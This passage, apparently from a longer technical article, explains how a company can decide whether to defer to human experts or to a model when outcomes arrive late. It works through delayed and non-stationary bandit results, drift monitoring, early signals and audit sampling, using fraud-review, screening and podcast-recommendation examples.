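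Rules that assume stable accuracy react much more slowly. If the company averages all her settled outcomes, and a year of them are at 92%, the average reaches 88% only after another year of outcomes at 84%. Including the wait for outcomes, the delay is 65 weeks and leads to 260 extra errors. An average over the latest four weeks of outcomes crosses 88% after two weeks, but its standard error is 1.4 points, so it will occasionally show a drop when her accuracy hasn't changed.

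If the analyst's accuracy keeps changing, the delay adds to the company's losses after each change. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes the extreme case. If the best option can change every D rounds and feedback takes D rounds, every piece of feedback is obsolete when it arrives, so nothing can be learned from it. T rounds contain T/D changes, each adding regret of order D, so the total regret is of order T.

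They also give a lower bound for any algorithm that ignores early signals. The benchmark here is the best option at every moment, which is more demanding than the best single option in hindsight. Suppose someone even tells the learner when each change happens. In a stable period of length l, a learner with K options still has regret of order √(Kl) from having to find the best one, plus D from waiting. Adding this up over the Γ + 1 equal periods that Γ changes create gives a worst-case regret of at least order

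min{T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D}

Three changes in the company's year create four stable periods of 13 weeks, so the term (Γ + 1)D alone is 4 × 1,300 = 5,200, which is all of the year's payments. The bound omits constant factors and allows for much larger gaps between options than the company's 4 points. In simulations by Vernade and colleagues with four options and three changes in 8,000 rounds, even a learner given the date of every change had regret that grew in proportion to time when delays were long. Their own algorithm uses early signals, and the delay adds to its regret only once rather than in every stable period.

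For gaps of 4 points, suppose the model's accuracy stays at 88% while the analyst's is sometimes 92% and sometimes 84%. In one version, a coin toss at regular intervals decides the analyst's accuracy. The result is unknown for 13 weeks after each toss, so any rule for choosing between the model and the analyst makes 26 extra errors on average during that time. In the other version, her accuracy strictly alternates between the two levels, and the company always uses whichever option did better in the latest settled outcomes. The table shows the extra errors per year, excluding the short time needed for testing.

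| Time between possible changes | Coin toss, best possible rule | Alternation, following the latest outcomes | Always using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 104 | 208 | 104 |
| 26 weeks | 52 | 104 | 104 |
| 52 weeks | 26 | 52 | 104 |

When the better option alternates every 13 weeks and outcomes arrive 13 weeks late, the latest outcomes always favor the wrong option. A company that follows them makes twice as many extra errors as one that ignores them. The outcomes become useful only if stable periods last longer than 26 weeks, twice the delay. A company that knew about the alternation could exploit it, but real experts don't change on a regular schedule.

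### Two tests of drift monitoring for models

Oda measured how late outcomes affect a monitor that compares an older set of records with a recent one. The monitor trains two classifiers to predict which set a record belongs to, one from the inputs alone and the other from the inputs and the outcome. If the inputs alone predict the set, the inputs have changed. If adding the outcome improves the prediction, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When the recent cases barely overlap with the old ones, the monitor reports that it can't compare them.

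With immediate outcomes, the monitor detected real drift 1,300 cases after it began. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 cases, the monitor took 2,300 cases to detect the drift, and with a delay of 2,000 it took 3,300. Each delay postponed detection by its own length. The delays didn't slow detection of virtual drift, because the classifier for the inputs doesn't need outcomes.

Both results should also apply to experts if we replace the outcome with whether the expert was right. A payments company could notice a harder case mix immediately but would have to wait 13 weeks for evidence of expert drift. The third result is also useful when an analyst moves from hotel bookings to electronics. Her old record doesn't show whether she has become worse, because none of the new cases resemble the old ones. However, Oda mostly used artificial data streams with one clean change each, and a gradual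 decline would take longer to detect.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested monitoring that used no outcomes on 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored its inputs, fraud scores and uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. When he added noise to the inputs, the combined monitoring score moved in all five periods, whether or not he also changed some outcomes. When he changed only the outcomes, by relabelling more and more frauds as honest, the combined score didn't move in any period, even though the model's predictions had become nearly worthless by the last one.

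That zero was inevitable, because the monitors never see the outcomes. It confirms the impossibility argument but doesn't show how often real fraud patterns change without affecting the inputs. The five successes out of five are also limited evidence, because they depended on a comparison that a working company can't make. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the change, and a working company has no unaltered copy of its data.

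In his study of 1.37 million loans, borrowers and lending standards changed so much between 2008 and 2018 that all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards, even without any artificial change. Reversing up to a quarter of the repayment outcomes again had no effect on the monitors, so a lender who was already getting constant alarms about harmless changes would have had no additional warning of a harmful one.

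Unlike these models, a human expert can start to answer the same inputs differently, and a company can observe that immediately. A fixed model's answers depend only on its inputs, so they can't reveal a change that the inputs don't.

### Signals that come before the outcomes

An 8-point drop in an analyst's accuracy often shows in her verdicts, her working speed or the first fraud reports, so a manager might object that the third premise is unrealistic. Suppose 12 of every 100 payments she reviews are fraudulent.

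| Per 100 payments | Frauds missed | Honest payments declined | Accuracy | All payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 4 | 4 | 92% | 12 |
| She misses more frauds | 12 | 4 | 84% | 4 |
| She declines more honest payments | 4 | 12 | 84% | 20 |
| She does more of both | 8 | 8 | 84% | 12 |

If only one kind of error becomes more common, the share of payments she declines changes sharply within a week or two. If both kinds increase equally, the share stays the same, although she makes twice as many errors. The share can also change while her accuracy stays the same. If 16 payments in 100 are now fraudulent and she catches all 4 additional frauds, she declines 16 instead of 12 and is still right 92% of the time. The adenoma detection rate similarly measures how often doctors reach a particular verdict. A warning sign appeared in this rate within three months, but doctors still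 disagree about the cause.

Review times can reveal haste, but unfortunately the Polish study doesn't report them. They are unlikely to reveal a drop in accuracy when an analyst works as carefully as ever but faces a new kind of fraud. They can also change without any effect on accuracy. The experienced Norwegian doctors took longer when they used the software, but they didn't find significantly more polyps. Solozobov lists decline rates, overrides and complaints among the signals a company could monitor, though his tests didn't include them. He thinks they appear days to weeks after the underlying change, and that a company can't distinguish that change from new policies, staffing or seasonal patterns.

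Early fraud reports are better evidence because they are real outcomes. Suppose half of all reports arrive within 30 days of payment, as in the earlier example, and the analyst now misses 8 frauds a week instead of 4. The company then expects 16 of these early reports, instead of 8, about payments made in the first four weeks after the fall. An alarm set at 14 reports would catch the fall 73% of the time and would go off 3% of the time if there were no fall. It would come about 8 weeks after the fall instead of 14 weeks.

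This works only if the speed of reporting hasn't changed and the new misses surface as quickly as the old ones. It also can't reveal legitimate payments that she wrongly declined.

Some falls in accuracy are therefore visible, as the objection holds, but steady signals still aren't reassuring. To treat them as proof of steady accuracy, a company would have to know how often the signals moved during past falls, and it will have few past falls to learn from. Even if the signals moved in all three of three past falls, they could still fail to move in up to 63% of falls, at 95% confidence.

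The company can instead weaken the second premise by checking some decisions directly. If it phones the cardholders of 10 randomly chosen payments a week and learns the truth from them, it collects its 90 outcomes in nine weeks and makes about 36 extra errors instead of 56. With 45 calls a week, it needs two weeks and makes about 8. Solozobov likewise recommends regular checks against the truth, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence that the organisation can tolerate. The answers have to come quickly, though. Gomes and colleagues warn that when conditions change, the cases chosen for labelling may be out of date by the time a slow human expert has labelled them.

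### An allowance for age

Without quick checks, the company can still admit that an old estimate is less certain than a new one. Suppose it assumes that the analyst's lead over the model could shrink by up to δ percentage points a week. A cautious estimate of her current accuracy is then

accuracy on settled cases − δ × average age of those cases in weeks

The model's accuracy can stay at 88% in this comparison because δ measures the change in the analyst's accuracy relative to the model's. With δ = 0.2 points a week and cases that are 13 weeks old, the analyst's accuracy falls from 92% to 89.4%, and the company continues to defer. A drift of about 0.31 points a week would erase her 4-point lead over those 13 weeks. If a review costs $3 and an error costs $100, the cost of review offsets 3 points of that lead, and a drift of about 0.08 points a week is enough to erase the remaining point.

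The 92% estimate also has a margin of error, and narrowing it requires older data. Ten weeks of settled outcomes contain 1,000 payments with an average age of 18 weeks. Subtracting a one-sided 95% margin of 1.4 points leaves a lead of 2.6 points, which drift of 0.14 points a week would erase over those 18 weeks. This drift limit falls to 0.12 points a week with four weeks of outcomes, because the margin is wider, and also with 26 weeks, because the greater age of the data outweighs the narrower margin.

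A company has to choose a value for δ, and the colonoscopy studies suggest very different ones. If the patients in Poland were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in 6 more patients per 100 over about 13 weeks, or 0.46 points a week. At that rate, the analyst would lose her lead before the first outcome arrived. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, even the pessimistic end of the interval is a fall of about 5 points in 42 weeks, or 0.12 points a week, which would leave most of her lead intact. A company's own records are a better guide than either study, but they are noisy. The difference between two ten-week averages for the same analyst has a standard error of 1.2 points even if nothing has changed.

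A steady weekly deduction suits fatigue or loss of practice better than a sudden fall. For a sudden fall, the company can estimate the probability that it has already happened. If there is a 1% chance each week that she drops from 92% to 84%, the chance that she has dropped in the last 13 weeks is about 12%, and her expected accuracy is still 91%. Deferring stops being worthwhile only when that 13-week chance reaches 50%, which requires a weekly risk of about 5%. Deducting the full 8 points as a worst case would end deferral however small the risk, and if she hadn't changed, the company would make 4 fewer correct decisions a week.

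The allowance can also exclude an expert permanently. Once the company stops deferring to her, her record gets older and the deduction grows by δ every week, so the company won't notice even a full recovery. Sending her randomly chosen payments, as Alves and colleagues recommend, would prevent this. At 10 payments a week, collecting 90 decisions takes nine weeks and the last outcome arrives 13 weeks later, so an analyst who recovers today can prove it in about five months.

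## Learning from early signals linked to the final outcome

An early signal is an observation that arrives soon after a decision and helps predict its outcome. Unlike a proxy label, it doesn't replace the outcome. The system still waits for outcomes and uses them to estimate how often a decision turns out to be right after each possible signal.

In the earlier example, two readers were each right 92% of the time and made independent errors, but using the second reader's verdict as a proxy label put the analyst's accuracy at 85%. A company that treats the verdict as an early signal first looks at payments more than 13 weeks old, whose outcomes are known. It finds that the analyst was right on 99% of the payments where the two readers agreed and 50% of those where they disagreed. It then applies these rates to new payments, counting each disagreement as half an error, and gets the correct 92%.

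### Recent signals and old outcomes

Vernade and colleagues designed an algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, for options that change while their outcomes are pending. In their running example, a service recommends books. The number of people who download a book can change quickly with its popularity, but they assume that a fixed share of those people will read it. The service sees downloads immediately and can learn that share from old recommendations.

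Let p(s|a) be the current probability that option a produces signal s, and let θ(s) be the average reward after signal s. The expected reward of option a is then

sum over all signals of p(s|a) × θ(s)

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each option, it counts how often each signal followed in the last W rounds. This gives an up-to-date estimate of p(s|a).
2. For each signal, it averages all the rewards that have arrived, however old they are and whichever option produced the signal. It adds a margin that shrinks as rewards accumulate.
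3. For each option, it considers all the signal probabilities that are plausible given the recent counts and takes the ones with the highest expected reward.
4. It picks the option with the highest result and sees the signal immediately. The reward enters the averages D rounds later.

In the simulations, the expected reward is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on which of three signals appears. The best option produces these signals with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its overall expected reward is 0.70. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, that falls to 0.28. The algorithm can detect the drop before it receives any rewards for choices made after the change, because it can estimate the new probabilities from recent signal counts and the expected reward for each signal stays the same.

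With K options, S signals and Γ changes in T rounds, the regret is at most of the following order, leaving out logarithms:

WΓ + T√(KS/W) + √(ST) + S(D + 1)

The first term covers the rounds after each change, up to W of them, when the recent counts still include old signals. The next two come from estimating the signal probabilities and the signal values. With the best choice of W, the first two terms together are of order T^(2/3) × (ΓKS)^(1/3).

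The delay D appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on the number of changes. NSD-UCRL2 waits out the delay only at the start, while it learns the average outcome that follows each signal, whereas a learner without signals has to wait after every change. Those averages stay the same when the options change. At the payments company, with two signals and a change every quarter, the delay terms over ten years are about 2,600 with signals and 52,000 without.

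The advantage in the delay term disappears if there are more signals than changes. The full bound is also loose. Including logarithmic factors but leaving out constants, it comes to about 23,000 errors over those ten years, while always choosing an option that is 4 points worse would cause only 2,080.

In the simulations with three changes in 8,000 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant beat every method that had no inside information, at delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. With a window of 400 rounds, the algorithm never settled on the best option, while windows of more than 1,000 rounds mixed old and new conditions and made the results erratic. Vernade and colleagues used 800 rounds, which would be eight weeks of payments at the company.

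### When a signal keeps its meaning

NSD-UCRL2 assumes that a signal means the same today as it did when the old outcomes were decided, and that its meaning doesn't depend on who made the decision.

Vernade and colleagues tested what happens when the choice of who decides affects the outcome directly as well as through the signal. In a fraction of the rounds, the signal was random and the reward depended only on the option. When that fraction was 10%, the algorithm did about as well as UCB, which ignores signals. At 30%, it failed in a case where the direct effect changed which option was best. The first option looked better based on its signals, at 0.70 versus 0.42, but the true values were 0.52 and 0.56, and UCB found the better option. When the options also changed and rewards came 500 rounds late, NSD-UCRL2 still clearly beat the standard methods if the fraction was small. At 50%, none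 of the methods could solve the problem.

In deferral, a customer complaint within three days is an obvious candidate for an early signal. Suppose a fifth of all fraud reports arrive that early. If the analyst approves 1,000 payments and 20 are fraudulent, 4 lead to an early complaint, and the other 996 payments include 16 frauds, or 1.6%. If she starts to miss twice as many frauds, there are 8 early complaints, and the other 992 payments include 32 frauds, or 3.2%. A complaint still means fraud, but a payment without one is now twice as likely to be fraudulent. A method that still uses the 1.6% rate would add about 16 frauds to the 8 early complaints and estimate 24 in total instead of 40.

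The fraud rate among payments without an early complaint also depends on who approved them. If 3% of the payments the model approves are fraudulent, the rate is 2.4% among those without an early complaint, compared with 1.6% for the analyst at her best. Early complaints therefore violate both conditions.

A second reader's verdict has the same weakness. The table shows what happens if the analyst's accuracy falls while the second reader's stays at 92%.

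| | Analyst at 92% | Analyst at 84% |
|---|---|---|
| The two agree | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| Analyst is right when they agree | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Analyst is right when they disagree | 50% | 31% |

Using the old values of agreement and disagreement, the company would estimate the analyst's new accuracy at 88.7% and the model's at 90.3%, so it would correctly rank the model first. But it would have underestimated the analyst's lead before the fall, at 1.7 points instead of 4. If a review costs $3 and an error costs $100, she must lead by 3 points to justify her fee, so the company would have stopped deferring to her while each review still gained it $1 on average.

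A complaint or a second verdict arrives after the analyst has already been right or wrong and is only evidence of which, whereas a download comes before the reading and makes it possible. As her errors become more common, she is more likely to have been wrong given the same evidence.

The reverse relation, how often each signal follows a right or wrong answer, may be more stable. If a fifth of missed frauds always lead to an early complaint, 8 complaints imply 40 missed frauds, whatever the analyst's error rate was before. If the second reader is still right 92% of the time, a fall in agreement from 85.3% to 78.6% implies that the analyst's accuracy is now 84%. A deferral system should therefore learn these rates and use them to estimate accuracy from the signals it sees. About 190 second readings would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in her accuracy, using a one-sided test at the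 5% level. At 100 payments a week, that takes about two weeks instead of 14, though the company has to pay for the readings.

Working backwards doesn't help if a new kind of fraud fools both readers, because they still agree. Shared errors can also make agreement between two analysts weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between a model and an analyst. In the earlier example of two analysts who shared six errors, the first was right on 90 of the 96 payments on which they agreed. The model agreed with the second analyst on 86 payments and was right on all of them. A system that applied the first analyst's accuracy rates for agreement and disagreement to the model would estimate the model's accuracy at 88% instead of 94% and defer to an analyst who is right only 92% of the time.

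An expert's stated confidence takes almost no effort to collect, but it is the least reliable of the three signals. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments. She is right on 78 of the 80 she is sure about and 14 of the 20 she is unsure about, so her overall accuracy is 92%. If payments become harder and she notices, she might be sure about only 51. Applying her earlier accuracy rates to the new split gives her correct overall accuracy, 84%, before any outcomes arrive. But if criminals learn to imitate honest customers, she may still be sure about 80 and be right on only 70 of them. Her accuracy has again fallen to 84%, but the estimate stays at 92% because her stated confidence hasn't changed. Like labels taken from her own verdicts, her stated confidence doesn't reflect errors she fails to notice.

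The analyst can say how sure they are, but the model only produces scores. The company could treat "the analyst is sure" and "the model scores above 90%" as separate signals instead of assuming that a signal means the same for both. But then it can't use outcomes for one to learn about the other, and it has to learn the meaning of more signal values from the same number of outcomes.

### How much early observations can help

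Even if a signal's meaning is stable, it may not improve the guarantees. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when it does. With K options, S possible signals and a fixed delay of d rounds, the best achievable regret in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, is of the following order:

| Relation between signal and loss | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
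| Random but fixed | √((K + min(S, d))T) |
| Adversarial | √((K + d)T) |

If an adversary chooses how the signals relate to the loss, the rate is the same as the standard rate for delayed feedback without signals. Early signals therefore improve the worst case only if their relation to the loss is fixed and there are fewer signals than rounds of delay. These rates are the same whether the options produce signals at random with fixed probabilities or in a pattern chosen by an adversary.

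The proof for an adversarial relation uses an example in which one option always produces one signal and all the others produce another. Since the learner knows which option it chose, the signal adds no information, and the adversary can still change the losses before the feedback arrives.

If the relation between signals and losses is fixed, the MetaBIO algorithm can use it to shorten the wait. It runs an ordinary algorithm for delayed feedback on estimated losses. When a signal appears for which at least d outcomes are already known, MetaBIO immediately passes on a slightly optimistic estimate of the average loss after that signal, as if it were the real loss. If fewer outcomes are known, it waits. The total delay in the ordinary algorithm's feedback is then at most 2Sd², however long it runs.

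For the payments company, with two signals and a delay of 1,300 payments, 2Sd² is 6.76 million, which equals the total delay over one year without signals. The guarantee therefore gives no reduction in the first year, but after ten years it limits the total delay to a tenth of what it would be without signals. The rate in the table also omits a one-time term of order d√S. Esposito and colleagues prove that this term is unavoidable if the adversary controls the signals and the horizon is long enough. Over ten years, the term is about 1,800 and the rate in the table is about 460, compared with 8,200 without useful signals.

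In simulations, MetaBIO clearly improved on the ordinary algorithm with three signals and delays of 50 to 200 rounds. The benefit shrank as the number of signals increased from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of only 4 rounds, using the signals made the results worse. A second version, MetaAdaBIO, avoids this by ignoring signals until the accumulated delay is large enough to justify using them.

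All these rates measure the learner against the best single option in hindsight, so they don't show how quickly it can adapt when an analyst becomes worse than the model. Esposito and colleagues leave guarantees against a changing benchmark for future work.

Baghi (2026), in *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits*, studies the opposite situation to NSD-UCRL2. The learner knows how often each option produces each signal, and these probabilities stay fixed, but the losses that follow a signal can change. The learner can then learn about several experts from one late outcome. Suppose three analysts produce a certain signal on 80%, 40% and 0% of their cases. If a case handled by the first analyst shows this signal and is later found to be an error, the algorithm assigns the second analyst half as much loss as the first, and the third none. In simulations with 200 options and six signals, the algorithm's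 regret was 68% lower than that of a well-tuned method that ignored signals when the delay was 10 rounds, and 32% lower when it was 200.

Drift can still cause regret when outcomes are shared. Baghi proves that even a learner that receives the exact average losses of all options from d rounds ago can be forced into regret of order √(dE), where E is the sum of the squared differences between the current losses and those from d rounds earlier. If d is 1,300 and the analyst's accuracy falls once by 8 points, E is 1,300 × 0.08², or about 8.3, and the bound is on the order of 100 errors.

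### Checking predictions against real outcomes

A company that can check some payments directly doesn't have to trust a signal's meaning. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the signal to predict the outcome and a sample of real outcomes to correct the prediction. If the company checks a case with probability ρ, its corrected value is

prediction + (real outcome − prediction) / ρ

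for a case that it checks, and the prediction alone for any other. On average, this equals the real outcome even if the prediction is poor, the signal's meaning has changed or the outcome depends on who decided. A poor prediction only makes the estimate noisier.

Suppose the analyst's accuracy has fallen to 84%, but the estimate based on the second reader's verdicts and their old values is still 88.7%. The company phones the cardholders for a randomly chosen tenth of her payments. On average, this check finds her right 4.7 points less often than predicted, and subtracting that gap lowers the estimate to 84%.

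The company can check some cases more often than others, as long as it records each case's probability of being checked. Lee and Kosorok check more often where competing decision rules would lead to different choices and where the signal leaves more doubt. At the old values, a payment is about equally likely to be right or wrong when the readers disagree, and almost certainly right when they agree. Under Lee and Kosorok's formula, the company would check disagreements about six times as often as agreements. In simulations, using both criteria led to lower regret than using only one.

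The method assumes that a check reveals the outcome immediately and that the only limit is the budget. A phone call to the cardholder comes close to this, but for a missed cancer there may be nothing to check until the disease becomes apparent.

### Outcomes that arrive in pieces

Often the outcome becomes visible gradually. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies podcast recommendations on Spotify, where success means that a listener returns to a show on many of the 59 days after first hearing it. The full count takes two months, but a partial count is available each day.

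Their model describes each show by its average listening on each of the 59 days. From older shows, it learns what a typical pattern looks like, how strongly the days vary together from show to show, and how much individual listeners differ. When the first days of data on a new show arrive, the model updates its estimate for all the days, including those still to come:

new estimate = old estimate + C (Σ + V)⁻¹ × (observed days − expected days)

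Here Σ describes how the observed days vary together across shows, V describes the noise from individual listeners, and C describes how the observed days vary with the full pattern. Suppose one early day and the final result each have a variance of 1 across shows and a correlation of 0.8. If the noise in the early figure also has a variance of 1, an early figure that is 1 above average raises the estimate of the final result by 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.4. With more listeners, the noise shrinks and this increase approaches 0.8.

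The algorithm chooses shows by Thompson sampling. It randomly draws a plausible average for each show from the current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw, so a show with uncertain prospects still gets some listeners.

The data covered 8.77 million listener histories, with 200 shows for training and 200 later ones for testing. Eight days of observations explained half of the variation in the shows' true averages, and a month explained 95%. In simulated recommendations over 180 days, an algorithm that waited for full results did poorly for the first 60 days. Another algorithm used a proxy label, which was whether the listener returned the day after discovering the show. It did about as well as the new method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that brought people back the next day. The new method kept improving and came close to an algorithm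 that received all results immediately.

The extended version of *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for learning from partial feedback. It equals the bound for waiting for full results, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the early observations become more informative, plus a small rounding error. If no full result has arrived, there are many listeners, and a single early figure has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, the factor is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the early figure is uninformative, the factor is 1.

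They also replaced the knowledge from older shows with an uninformative starting estimate, and the algorithm's regret was then about as high as that of the algorithm that waited. Partial feedback had helped only because the model started with an estimate of how early listening relates to later listening.

Spotify then compared two ranking systems in a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users. One used only complete 60-day results to estimate how often listeners return, and the other also used partial results. For recently released shows, adding partial results led to nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation seen and more than 50% more days of listening. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7%, while first listens fell slightly. The trial did not include deliberate exploration, so it supports the predictive model but doesn't test the Thompson sampling.

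### Fraud, diagnosis and reoffending

None of these studies used human experts as the options. Vernade and colleagues, Esposito and colleagues, and Baghi used simulated data. Lee and Kosorok used both simulated data and records of people watching videos, and Zhang and colleagues' options were podcasts. Unlike podcasts, human experts can get tired, and they may change their behaviour because someone is tracking their early results. For example, an analyst might do so if her stated confidence affects how many cases she gets.

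In fraud detection, the Bayesian model seems best suited to judging a new analyst. Fraud reports on her first approvals arrive day by day, and the records of former analysts show how early reports relate to the total after 13 weeks. But an analyst with 1,000 approvals and a 2% error rate has only 20 fraud reports, while a typical show in the Spotify data had 5,800 listener histories. Few companies have had 200 analysts from whom to learn the starting estimates. The model also assumes that a show appeals to later listeners as much as to earlier ones, so it would average out expert drift. Combining it with the short window of NSD-UCRL2 might help, but estimates from so few reports would be very noisy.

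In breast screening, false alarms come to light before missed cancers, so a radiologist who flags fewer women will look better at first, even if she misses more cancers. The Bayesian model could learn that few early false alarms tend to predict more missed cancers, a relationship that a proxy label can't represent. To learn this, the model would need complete follow-up data on the patients of many radiologists, and the relationship could change when a hospital buys new scanners.

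The main obstacle with reoffending is that a signal's meaning depends on the judge. Suppose a defendant misses his first check-in with a supervising officer. If the judge ordered close supervision, someone may call him the same day and prevent a missed court date. If the judge ordered little supervision, the missed check-in may be a much worse sign. A court would have to learn how the signal relates to the outcome separately for each judge, with fewer cases for each. Detained defendants, like declined payments, produce neither the signal nor the outcome.

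An organisation can test both conditions on its own records by comparing how often decisions with the same signal were right in different periods and for different decision-makers. Because the test needs settled outcomes, the payments company can use it to show that a signal kept its meaning until 13 weeks ago, but not that it still has that meaning today.
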